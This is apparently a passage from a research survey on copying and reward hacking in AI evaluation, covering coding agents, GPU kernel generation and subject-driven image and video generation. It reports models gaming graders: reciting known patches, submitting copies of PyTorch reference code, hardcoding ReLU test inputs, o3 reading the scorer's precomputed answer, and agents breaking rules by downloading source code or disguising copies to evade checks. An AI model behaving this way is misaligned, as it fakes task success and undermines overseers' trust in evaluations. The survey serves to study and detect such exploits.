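Shen and colleagues suggested that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the original fix. Agents may also find the right fix more often, and some bugs have an obvious one. Two competent programmers stopping a program from reading past the end of a list may well add the same check in the same place. The reviewers judged similarity, so their agreement with DiffBLEU doesn't show that the matching patches came from memory. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not trace patches to training data that companies keep private.

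To make old fixes less useful, the researchers moved old bugs into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. On the resulting benchmark, the agents' flagged shares fell to 0.0%, 1.4% and 0.9%. That drop would be expected if the agents had been reciting fixes from memory, but the new tasks were also harder. The researchers had chosen bugs whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, and about 40% of the patches scored 0 because they changed a different part of the program from the reference fix. An agent that can't find the bug won't match the developer's patch, even if it remembers that patch.

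Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRepair*, found far less similarity on the original 300 tasks. Their agent, which used GPT-5.2, submitted 298 patches and solved 73% of the tasks. None of its patches was identical to the developer's. Fu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of changed lines in both patches by the number in either. The average was 0.1177, and 296 patches scored below 0.70. The agent often edited the same files as the developer, with an average file overlap of 0.5836, but it usually made different changes. Fu and colleagues concluded that it rarely reproduced the known fixes.

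Different scoring methods explain at least part of the disagreement. Suppose a developer adds four lines: a check, an error message, a return statement and a closing bracket. An agent adds the same lines but rewords the message and puts a comment above the check. The two patches contain six distinct lines and share three of them, so their line overlap is 0.5. DiffBLEU removes the comment and replaces the message with a placeholder, which makes the patches identical. Line overlap also falls when an agent writes a long patch, even if it contains the developer's entire fix. The successful patches in Fu and colleagues' study changed a median of 32 lines.

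Low line overlap therefore rules out widespread word-for-word copying by this agent, but not the reuse of remembered ideas. A high DiffBLEU score can result from memory or from the agent and the developer independently solving a simple problem in the same way. The agents and models also differed, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between them.

### Whether the reward increases recitation

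None of this work directly shows that rewarding patch similarity makes a model recite more. OpenAI and Shen and colleagues tested commercial models whose training rewards are not public, so the recitation they found may come entirely from earlier training on public code. SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade used similarity rewards, but the share of bugs their models fixed doesn't measure how often the models reproduced known patches. Yang and colleagues counted exact matches, but on projects kept out of the training data, every model they tested scored below 5%, which they considered too low to tell the models apart.

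SWE-RL's exact-match reward is the closest thing to a test of whether the model recited patches from memory. The model could earn it only by matching the developer's fix word for word, and the reward stayed near zero. A model that remembered many of the patches should have earned it easily, so this is evidence against widespread verbatim recitation in that model, though it doesn't rule out near-copies. Wang and colleagues may have removed some well-known fixes from their training data, because they kept only tasks on which fewer than four of eight sampled patches had a similarity above 0.5.

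Both SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade showed their gains on SWE-bench Verified, where a remembered patch can pass the tests. OpenAI did not examine the models used in those studies, so nobody knows how much of the improvement, if any, came from better recall. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for patch similarity and the second for passing tests, and then compare how often each copy reproduced fixes from before and after the original model's training cutoff.

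## Programs checked against a reference implementation, 2025–2026

Graders that compare a model's patch with the developer's fix keep that fix out of the prompt. But a model asked to write a faster version of a program has to see the original, because the original defines what the new version must do. Graders such as KernelBench's compare the two programs' outputs instead of their text, so they pass any correct program, including an unchanged copy of the original.

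Most of the evidence concerns *GPU kernels*, small programs that carry out many calculations at once on a graphics processor. Neural networks depend on them, and few programmers can write fast ones. KernelBench's reference programs use PyTorch, a neural network library with well-tuned kernels for common operations, and the model must write faster kernels of its own. One common method is *fusion*, which combines several operations in one kernel so that the processor doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

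### What a copy earned in Kevin

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models on 180 KernelBench tasks to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for graphics processors. They scored each program as follows:

score = 0.3 + (PyTorch's time / new program's time) if the output is correct; otherwise 0

A copy of the PyTorch program is correct and runs at 1.0 times the original's speed, so it scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel that is correct but takes twice as long scores 0.8.

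At first, genuine kernels seldom beat the copy. Before this training, QwQ-32B, the open model that was trained into Kevin, produced a correct kernel in 11% of attempts, even with eight rounds of revision per attempt, and one at least as fast as PyTorch in only 3%.

Suppose a GRPO group of 16 programs contains 12 failures, three genuine kernels at half speed and one copy. The copy gets an advantage of +2.58 and each genuine kernel gets +1.37, so training reinforces both, but the copy more strongly. If copying spreads until the group is half copies and half slow genuine kernels, each genuine kernel gets an advantage of −1. Baronio and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that when a model can't write correct kernels, the hacked ones may be the only ones that get any reward.

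In the researchers' early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often ended up copying the reference implementation. They found three forms of copying and added a rule against each.

| What the model submitted | Score 0 if the code contains |
|---|---|
| The PyTorch code itself | `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` |
| A faulty CUDA kernel, with the PyTorch code as a fallback | `try` or `except` |
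| A program that inherits its behavior from the reference | `pass` |

The last rule works because a program that inherits everything from the reference needs no code of its own, and Python programmers write `pass` in an empty block.

Baronio and colleagues also switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model, but some hacking continued. On tasks with several operations, the model wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers responded by giving a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators.

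### What the string rules also reject

Rules like these search for text that often accompanies copying, so they can reject code that doesn't copy. A search for `torch.nn` also matches `torch.nn.Parameter`, the standard way to store a network's weights. The best example in *Kevin*, a fused convolution kernel that ran 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch, uses `torch.nn.Parameter`, so the rule would have scored it 0 if applied literally. The actual filter presumably made the same exceptions as the prompt, which allowed `Parameter` and a few other parts of `torch.nn`.

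A plain text search for `pass` would reject a kernel whose comments mention "a single pass over the data", and a search for `try` would match the word "entry". A filter that parses the code could ignore comments and partial words, but it would still reject code that uses `try` and `except` for an ordinary purpose, such as checking whether the processor supports a feature.

The ban on PyTorch operators has a larger drawback. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose new kernels accounted for 86.15% of its running time on the graphics processor. The program still used PyTorch for one convolution, because the library version is very hard to beat. A programmer who wanted speed might well do the same, but Baronio and colleagues' rule would give this program no credit. The rule suits their task, which was to write everything in CUDA, better than it suits the general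 aim of making programs faster.

A model can pass a check for a required string without writing the kind of program the check is meant to ensure. AutoTriton, a 2025 model, was trained to write programs in Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels. It was rewarded for correct programs only if they contained `@triton.jit`, the marker that declares a kernel. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of its programs for KernelBench's single-operation tasks. Some programs declared a kernel but never called it.

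### Six ways to leave the work to PyTorch

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues identified six kinds of hack while training OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels (*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, 2026). They first applied a static check, which examines the code without running it. The check follows every name from the program's entry point and requires at least one new kernel to be reachable. Liu and colleagues instead recorded which kernels ran, and marked a program incorrect if none did.

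| Kind of hack | What the program does | Static check | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own operator | Catches it | Catches it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel but never calls it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the new kernel in a branch that never runs | Misses it | Catches it |
| Identity kernel | Runs PyTorch, then copies the result with a new kernel | Misses it | Misses it |
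| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unused output | Runs a new kernel and discards the result | Misses it | Misses it |

The last two columns follow from how the checks work, not from measured detection rates, assuming the program contains no other new kernel. PyTorch still does the actual computation in every case, so these are all reference-copying exploits.

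To find hacks that the static check missed, Tehrani and colleagues had GPT-5 read each program. Its instructions listed the known kinds of hack and included a label for unfamiliar ones. A model judge can recognize that adding zero is pointless, which neither automatic check can do, but it can make mistakes. Liu and colleagues considered such judges imprecise and preferred to measure what ran.

### Changing what a copy is worth

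Liu and colleagues described copying the reference as an easy way to earn reward without learning to write kernels. Their basic reward gave a correct program 1 point plus its speedup, capped at 3, so a copy earned 2. They then added a third term, the share of the program's running time on the graphics processor that its new kernels accounted for:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in new kernels / total time) if the output is correct; otherwise 0

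The table compares the rewards for five programs. The Kevin column leaves out the string rules, and the last column includes both the new term and the check that a new kernel runs.

| Program | Speed relative to PyTorch | Time in new kernels | Kevin | Dr. Kernel, basic | Dr. Kernel, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | any | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain copy | 1.0 | 0% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
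| Copy with one trivial kernel | 1.0 | 0.014% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Genuine but slow | 0.5 | 100% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Genuine and fast | 1.2 | 100% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The run-time check removes the reward for a plain copy. The time-share term then ranks slow but genuine work above a copy with a new kernel for just one trivial operation. Liu and colleagues call such a copy *lazy optimization*, and the 0.014% comes from one of their examples.

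The new term doesn't penalize a copy padded with a useless kernel. If all the running time is on the graphics processor, padding that takes 5% of the total lowers the speedup to 0.95 and raises the time share to 0.05. The two still add up to 1, so the padded copy gets a reward of 2, the same as an unpadded copy got under the basic reward.

A filter on the training data handles most of these cases. Liu and colleagues discarded every program whose new kernels took 30% or less of the running time, kept every program above 40%, and kept a proportion of those in between that rose with the kernels' share. A lazy or lightly padded copy might still earn 2 points, but the model wouldn't learn from it.

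With the run-time check, the share of hacked programs from the 14-billion-parameter model fell during training from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's multi-operation tasks. If hacks were counted using that check alone, the count would miss kernels that ran but did nothing useful. A smaller model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps.

Requiring a clear speedup also exposes copies, because a copy can measure slightly faster than PyTorch by chance. AutoTriton was at least as fast as PyTorch on 30.6% of attempts at the multi-operation tasks but reached 1.2 times PyTorch's speed on only 9.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel, the figures were 49.2% and 25.6%.

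A strict speed threshold used as a training reward would give no reward for a copy, but it would also give none for most early genuine work. Baronio and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when training stalled after they removed the 0.3 points for correctness. Raising the correctness reward to 1 didn't help either, because the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored fewer ways to make them faster.

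Another option is to compare the new program with something faster than the original. Tehrani and colleagues measured speed against TorchInductor, a PyTorch compiler that fuses operations automatically:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speedup)) if the output is correct; otherwise 0

If a copy of the uncompiled program ran at 0.7 times the compiled program's speed, it would earn 0.48. A genuine kernel would earn 0.43 at half the compiled program's speed, 0.55 at the same speed and 0.77 at twice the speed. The faster baseline lowers the copy's reward, but the copy would still earn more than a genuine kernel running at half the compiled program's speed. The checks described above prevent this by setting the copy's reward to 0.

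Training raised the share of GPT-5's kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share of problems on which the model beat the compiler rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to a reward that put little emphasis on speed.

### Exploits that don't copy the reference

Some programs pass the comparison without doing the required computation or using the reference program. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case when they tested seven models on KernelBench. One task was to speed up ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input.

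GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognized the dimensions of the test data and returned the input unchanged. For data of any other size, it used a genuine kernel. On the test data, the program appeared to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch. This reward hack exploited the choice of test inputs and would have failed if they had included negative numbers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The ReLU shortcut fails on the negated inputs. The tests changed the outcome for at least one model on 14% of the problems, but that isn't the rate of hacking, because they also caught legitimate kernels whose rounding errors became serious only for large or very small numbers.

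More test inputs can't help when the task itself is faulty. One KernelBench problem reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the row's average. Since each row now has only one number, the result is always zero. A program that returns zeros is therefore correct for every input, and on three such problems models could record speedups of 30 to 200 times. Zhang and colleagues removed all three.

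They also found that a near-copy could pass a speed test. Recent Nvidia processors have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices faster with slightly less precision. One line of code turns it on, but KernelBench timed PyTorch with it off. On 24% of the problems, turning on TF32 alone makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast. A copy that ran exactly 1.5 times as fast because of TF32 would score 1.8 under Kevin's formula without containing a new kernel.

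With TF32 enabled for the baseline and extra test inputs added, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of the drop came from the faster baseline. On multi-operation tasks, the faster baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The original figure was misleading mainly because the comparison was unrealistic, not because most of the kernels were hacks.

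After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed their code and agreed on six suspected hacks, and people confirmed four of them. All four depended on knowing the test inputs, which the standard prompt includes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs from the prompt and had the models write new kernels, none of these hacks still worked.

### Taking the answer from the grader

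A program can also copy the reference's output instead of its code. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench allowed this by accident. The grader ran the reference first, and the new program could then receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the new program first.

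METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately exploited a similar weakness. When asked for a faster program, the model wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already calculated. In a replication of METR's findings, an agent copied the reference model instead of producing its own, despite instructions not to.

These cases are harder to prevent with rules about code, because the submitted program may contain nothing from the reference. A more direct solution is to keep the expected answer where the program can't reach it.

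### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

The incentive to copy is stronger when the task is to rebuild a complete application. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per task, compare the new program's behavior with the original's.

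Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original program failed, so an agent that submitted the original would have passed every test. None of the nine models they tested did so on any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

Reusing the original program is an exploit here because the task is meant to test whether an agent can design and write software. The task instructions quoted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) disqualify any agent that finds the source code, wraps the original program or installs the original tool. They also forbid searching for the source, even if the agent recognizes the program.

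By default, Yang and colleagues cut off internet access and set the original program's file permissions so that agents could run it but not read it. They then tested four models with internet access, but still told them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges reviewed each run. A majority of the judges flagged cheating on 1% of tasks for GPT-5 mini, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

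Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs. The percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with the highest rates. An agent that looks up the source doesn't necessarily copy it. Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect violations.

The offline runs show little sign of wholesale copying. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Yang and colleagues also required models to use a different programming language from the original, to make it harder to recite remembered code. Scores fell for two Claude models, rose for all three GPT models and changed little for the rest, so recitation probably didn't explain most of the scores.

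Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents reused the original program in more varied ways. The agents had to write their own implementation without using the internet or copying the original program or its source into the submission. Some downloaded the source and built it. Others submitted a thin wrapper that ran the original program, or included a ready-made library from it. Some also disguised copies of the original to get past the checks.

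Agents may have broken some rules because they forgot them, but forgetting can't explain 10 of the 12 violating runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on the two tasks Salle and colleagues checked. When a long run fills a model's memory, the agent replaces its history with a summary, and on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules. In those 10 runs, the model broke a rule before any summary, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

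GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex broke rules later. In 15 of the 21 runs where they broke a rule, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped that rule. But almost all of these models' summaries dropped rules, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations. Across all the models, agents later broke 0.6% of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

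Every violation in that comparison involved the internet. Cutting off access, as Yang and colleagues do by default, would prevent such violations whether or not the agent remembered the rule. But it wouldn't stop an agent from reproducing source code from memory, as models did with developers' patches. Salle and colleagues found apparent cases of this, in which agents recreated the original program's structure and exact file names without going online.

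## Images and videos of a given subject, 2022–2026

A user might give an image generator a few photographs of a dog and ask for a picture of it running on a beach. Researchers call this *subject-driven generation* and have extended it from pets and belongings to people's faces and to video. As with GPU kernels, the model has to be given the exemplar, because only the photographs show what this dog looks like. A kernel grader can time the new program, but no test that simple shows whether a picture keeps the dog's markings while changing its pose, lighting and surroundings to fit the prompt.

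### What the usual scores reward

Most studies still score likeness with the protocol *DreamBooth* used in 2022, which *Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for both images and video. Two scores, CLIP-I and DINO, compare the generated picture with the reference photographs, and a third, CLIP-T, compares it with the text prompt.

If there is one reference photograph, returning it unchanged gets the best possible CLIP-I and DINO scores, whatever the prompt. The copy can score poorly on CLIP-T when the prompt asks for a different scene. But if the prompt asks for the photographed dog on a beach, a model could do fairly well on all three scores by pasting the dog, in its original pose, onto a picture of a beach.

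Likeness scores can also be high when a generated picture lacks a feature that identifies its subject. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. The generated pictures left out the spot but still scored high on CLIP similarity, which mostly reflects an image's general content. The paper instead uses the generated picture to search a gallery of real photographs that the model hasn't seen, showing the right animal and others that look like it. The score is high when the right animal's photographs rank first.

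This test detects a missing spot but doesn't penalize pasting, because a pasted reference is a real photograph of the right animal. Real photographs scored 0.803 out of 1 on the test when the search used a network trained to recognize individual animals.

As with *DreamBooth*, a copy of one photograph can still win when the grader uses several. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) scores faces against an anchor built from a set of photographs, and a copy can win there too. If the anchor is the average of four photographs' vectors, and any two photographs of the person have a similarity of 0.521, a copy of one of the four scores 0.80, while a new, real photograph scores only 0.65.

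### The copy-paste measure

Pasting is easier to detect if the grader can also compare the output with a *held-out target*, a true picture of the subject withheld from the model. *FlashFace* (2024) used four reference photographs and one target photograph for each of 200 people. It took the generated face's highest similarity to any reference and subtracted its similarity to the target, so a large difference suggests pasting.

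Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, developed a similar measure for MultiID-Bench, a benchmark with 435 test cases. Each case has a real photograph of one to four people, a separate reference photograph of each person, and a prompt that describes the real photograph. The model gets the references and the prompt, and the real photograph is the held-out target. The measure uses the angles between the faces' vectors, which are larger when the faces are less alike:

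copy-paste = (θ_gt − θ_gr) / θ_tr

θ_gt is the angle between the generated face and the target, θ_gr is the angle between the generated face and the reference, and θ_tr is the angle between the target and the reference. The result is 1 for a copy of the reference, −1 for a perfect match with the target, and 0 for a face equally far from both.

Suppose a woman looks serious in the reference and laughs in the target, and the two faces are 60 degrees apart.

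| Generated face | Angle to reference | Angle to target | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0° | 60° | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Serious face, slightly altered | 30° | 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same woman, laughing | 50° | 40° | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| A stranger | 90° | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A picture of a stranger scores 0 for copy-paste, which looks like a good result, so the measure is meaningful only alongside a likeness score. For single-person pictures, Xu and colleagues ranked models on copy-paste only if their outputs had an average similarity to the target above 0.40. The table gives some of their single-person results.

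| Output | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| Copy of the reference | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Models that produced better likenesses generally copied more. The main exception was WithAnyone, the researchers' own model. *FlashFace*, using its simpler measure, had also found that InstantID had a strong tendency to paste in the reference face.

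On single-person pictures, a plain copy of the reference beat every model on similarity to the target, which Xu and colleagues had made their main score because they expected it to penalize excessive copying. Two real photographs of the same person resembled each other more than any model's output resembled the target. Withholding the target reduced the copy's score from 1 to 0.521, but the copy still ranked first, and only the copy-paste measure detected the copying.

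Ten people also rated 230 sets of generated pictures, and the copy-paste measure correlated moderately (0.44) with their ratings of copying. The measure is probably more reliable for comparing models than for judging a single picture.

A held-out target can reveal copying only if the model hasn't memorized it. Many of the benchmark's pictures of three or four people came from television series. On groups of this size, GPT-4o's faces closely resembled both the targets and the references, yet its copy-paste score was only 0.048. One of its images included someone from the series who was not in any of the reference photographs. Xu and colleagues took the low score as a sign that the measure can distinguish understanding a face from copying it, but a model that had memorized the target photographs would also get a low score.

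Some copying is useful, since a user may want to keep a hairstyle or a pair of earrings. WithAnyone therefore has an optional setting that carries over more of the reference's appearance. Turning it up raises both similarity to the reference and the copy-paste score.

### How training pictures teach pasting

Image generators can learn to paste in a reference face without a reinforcement learning reward. Few datasets contain several photographs of each person, so developers often take a face from a picture and train the model to reproduce that same picture. The model can then do well in training by pasting the face, since it already matches the target.

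Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, measured this effect while building a model that puts faces at chosen positions in a picture. The table shows results for three successive versions of the model, tested on the MultiID-Bench pictures with three or four people.

| Training | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the picture the face came from | 0.494 | 0.836 | 0.518 |
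| Also swap in other photographs and degrade the faces | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.071 |
| Also train on facial similarity (final model) | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.186 |

The first version copied so literally that it left a photographic face in what was supposed to be line art. For the second, Yuan replaced a gradually increasing share of the reference faces, up to one half, with other photographs of the same person, and altered the faces with blur, noise and color changes. This removed most of the copying but also most of the likeness. Adding a training loss based on face-recognition vectors recovered much of the likeness.

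A developer who chose the version with the highest similarity to the held-out target would have chosen the first one, which pasted.

Xu and colleagues got a cleaner result from a similar change. On two-person pictures, using different photographs of the same person in half of the training samples reduced the copy-paste score from 0.239 to 0.161, while similarity to the target barely changed, from 0.406 to 0.405.

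### Rewarding likeness and difference

*DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what a likeness reward does. The study used GRPO to train FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, with 21 pictures per group, and compared a reward for likeness, a reward for difference and a combination of the two.

The likeness reward, *VSM*, divides the generated picture and the reference into grids and finds the places that show corresponding parts of the subject. It then calculates the share of those places that look alike.

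The difference reward, *nSSM*, compares the structure of the two pictures. For each picture, it calculates how similar every grid cell is to every other cell, which gives a kind of map of the subject's layout and pose. If ρ is the correlation between the two maps, then:

nSSM = 1 − ρ

| Training | DINO | VSM | Structural diversity (nSSM) | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.283 |
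| Likeness reward only | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.278 |
| Difference reward only | 0.520 | 0.562 | 0.704 | 0.287 |
| Both, with a gate | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.279 |

Rewarding likeness alone raised DINO similarity from 0.594 to 0.670 and cut structural diversity from 0.659 to 0.608. The reward did not include DINO, so the model had learned to do more than exploit a quirk of VSM. Its pictures often repeated the reference's pose and viewpoint, and some kept the reference's visual style when the prompt asked for another. The model copied more, but probably not wholesale, since diversity fell by only about 8%. Wang, Li and colleagues did not count near-copies.

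Rewarding difference alone made the pictures more varied, but some lost the features that identified the subject. The model could also raise this reward by adding fine textures instead of changing the pose. Averaging neighboring grid cells before comparing the pictures reduced this second kind of reward hacking.

The combined method has two stages. For the first 3,200 steps, the model is free to explore, with nSSM as the only reward. For the next 3,200, it gets a gated reward, in which likeness matters only below a threshold of 0.5:

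reward = nSSM if VSM is at least 0.5; otherwise nSSM − 5 × (0.5 − VSM)²

The table shows the second-stage reward for four possible pictures of a dog. The VSM column also shows the reward each picture would get for likeness alone.

| Picture | VSM | nSSM | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the photograph | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Same dog in a new pose | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Markings slightly wrong, new pose | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
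| A different dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The exact copy now receives the lowest reward instead of the highest. Likeness above 0.5 adds no reward, so the model gains nothing by pasting in the dog once it is recognizable. But the penalty is mild just below the threshold, and the dog with slightly wrong markings receives a higher reward than the correct one.

The gate improved modestly on the original model, raising DINO from 0.594 to 0.600 and structural diversity from 0.659 to 0.689. However, the method used that diversity measure in training, and the overlap between the subject's outlines in the two pictures stayed at 0.694. CLIP-T fell slightly. Still, none of the weighted sums of the two rewards that Wang, Li and colleagues tried improved both likeness and diversity.

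The settings are hard to choose in advance. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the DINO score to 0.560, even though a higher threshold should protect likeness. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 50 lowered the score to 0.583, which Wang, Li and colleagues attributed to unstable training. They reported one result per setting, so chance could account for some of these differences.

A reward for following the prompt doesn't necessarily prevent copying. In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained UNO, another subject-driven generator, on two equally weighted rewards. One was DINO similarity to the reference, with the background removed. The other was HPS-v3, a model of human preferences that they used to measure how well a picture matched its prompt.

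| Training | DINO | CLIP-T | HPS-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Equal weights | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Prompt weighted 1.5 times as much | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Customized-GRPO | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

With equal weights, HPS-v3 fell by almost half even though it was one of the rewards. The final DINO score, 0.861, is higher than the 0.774 that Ruiz and colleagues measured between real photographs of the same subject. The two studies may have calculated DINO differently, but the comparison suggests that the generated pictures had become more like the reference than a new photograph of the subject would be.

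Customized-GRPO, the researchers' own method, makes it harder for a gain in likeness to cancel out a failure to follow the prompt. It adds a term based on the product of the two rewards' advantages:

advantage = weighted sum of the two advantages + 0.5 × tanh(likeness advantage × prompt advantage)

The function tanh keeps the extra term between −0.5 and 0.5. If a near-copy has a likeness advantage of 1.5 and a prompt advantage of −1, with both weights at 1, the ordinary sum is 0.5, so training would reinforce the copy. The product of the two advantages is −1.5, which makes the extra term about −0.45 and reduces the total to 0.05. When both advantages are negative, the method subtracts the extra term instead, so that a picture that does poorly on both measures doesn't get a bonus.

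The method also changes the weights as the model generates each picture, giving the prompt more weight in the early steps, which establish the overall composition, and likeness more weight later, when the details appear. People who compared the trained model's pictures with the original model's preferred the trained model for likeness 54% of the time and the original 21% of the time. For following the prompt, the figures were 50% and 22%.

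### Anchored evaluation of video

Video models can paste too. *AnyID* (2026), which introduced a rival model, attributes the top subject-consistency score of a model called SkyReels-A2 to "copy-paste".

Wang, Deng and colleagues designed *anchored evaluation*, which has two probes, to test whether video models can do more than paste from reference pictures. It steers the model with part of a held-out target, then compares the resulting video with the full target instead of with the reference pictures.

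*Viewpoint control* uses 100 scanned three-dimensional objects. A program takes one view of an object and projects it along a 49-frame camera path. Any surface hidden in the original view appears as a hole, and the model has to fill it in using three reference pictures from other angles.

*Degradation–recovery* uses product photographs and demonstration videos, such as someone opening a backpack, for 100 items on Amazon. The researchers mix the video's internal representation with random noise, giving the noise a weight of 0.972 and the video 0.028. The model then has to recover the video with the help of the product photographs, which show the item in a different setting.

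Both probes run twice, first with reference pictures that differ from the target and then with frames from the target itself. Everything else stays the same, so the improvement between the two runs, called the *copying gain*, measures how much a model benefits from references it can copy directly.

The researchers tested seven models. Each score in the table below is the average of two measures of image similarity, DINO and GME. The conventional score compares freely generated videos with the references, and the two probe columns show scores for references that differ from the target. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

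| Model | Conventional score | Viewpoint control | Degradation–recovery | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.819 | 0.722 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.805 | 0.739 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.846 | 0.764 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.821 | 0.720 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.745 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.849 | 0.784 | 0.053 |

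Phantom-14B came last on the conventional score but first on both probes, viewpoint control and degradation–recovery. VACE-14B came first on the conventional score but fifth on viewpoint control and third on degradation–recovery.

The conventional scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the copying gain. Seven models are a small sample, but the correlation is still about 0.84 without the two models that had the largest gains. The correlation across all seven models is also 0.84 when a pixel-by-pixel comparison measures the gain on viewpoint control. Scores from OpenS2V-Nexus, a separate conventional benchmark, had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain.

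Wang, Deng and colleagues concluded that conventional scores largely measure the ability to copy. They added that a high score with the true frames is not always due to copying.

They also collected 2,000 human comparisons, 400 for the conventional test and 400 for each of the two versions of each probe. The automatic ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.82 to 0.91 for the anchored tests but only 0.14 for the conventional one.

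The raters' instructions may account for part of that difference. In the anchored tests, raters saw the true target, so they were judging much the same thing as what the automatic score measures. In the conventional test, they judged overall video quality as well as likeness, and if two videos seemed otherwise equal, they were told to prefer the one with fewer unnatural signs of copying. The raters also considered Phantom-14B and VACE-14B about equally faithful to the subject, so their judgments contradict the large gap in the conventional scores but don't show that Phantom-14B is much better.

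Anchored evaluation limits copying more than MultiID-Bench does, because it controls the starting point or the camera path as well as withholding the target. But it requires access to a model's intermediate steps, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models. The researchers did not report how a still copy of a reference picture would score against the target frames.

Wang, Deng and colleagues emphasize that copying is sometimes the right response, such as when the user asks for the view shown in the reference picture. When the references were true frames from the target, VACE-14B scored highest on both probes. Phantom-14B used them less well, and in free generation it tended to show an object from a new angle even when the prompt exactly described the reference picture.

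Given the true final view of an object, VACE-14B matched that view well but became less accurate at the angles in between. SkyReels-A2 did the same, scoring 0.845, 0.823 and 0.870 at three successive points on the camera path.

The researchers think training data explains much of the contrast. Phantom trained on reference pictures from a different video than the one it had to produce, while VACE and SkyReels-A2 trained on pictures from the same clip. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish the cause, but it fits what Xu and colleagues found, and what Yuan found, when they changed the training photographs. None of the seven models reliably both copied the references when they matched the requested view and adapted them when they didn't.

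## Image editing and style transfer, 2025–2026
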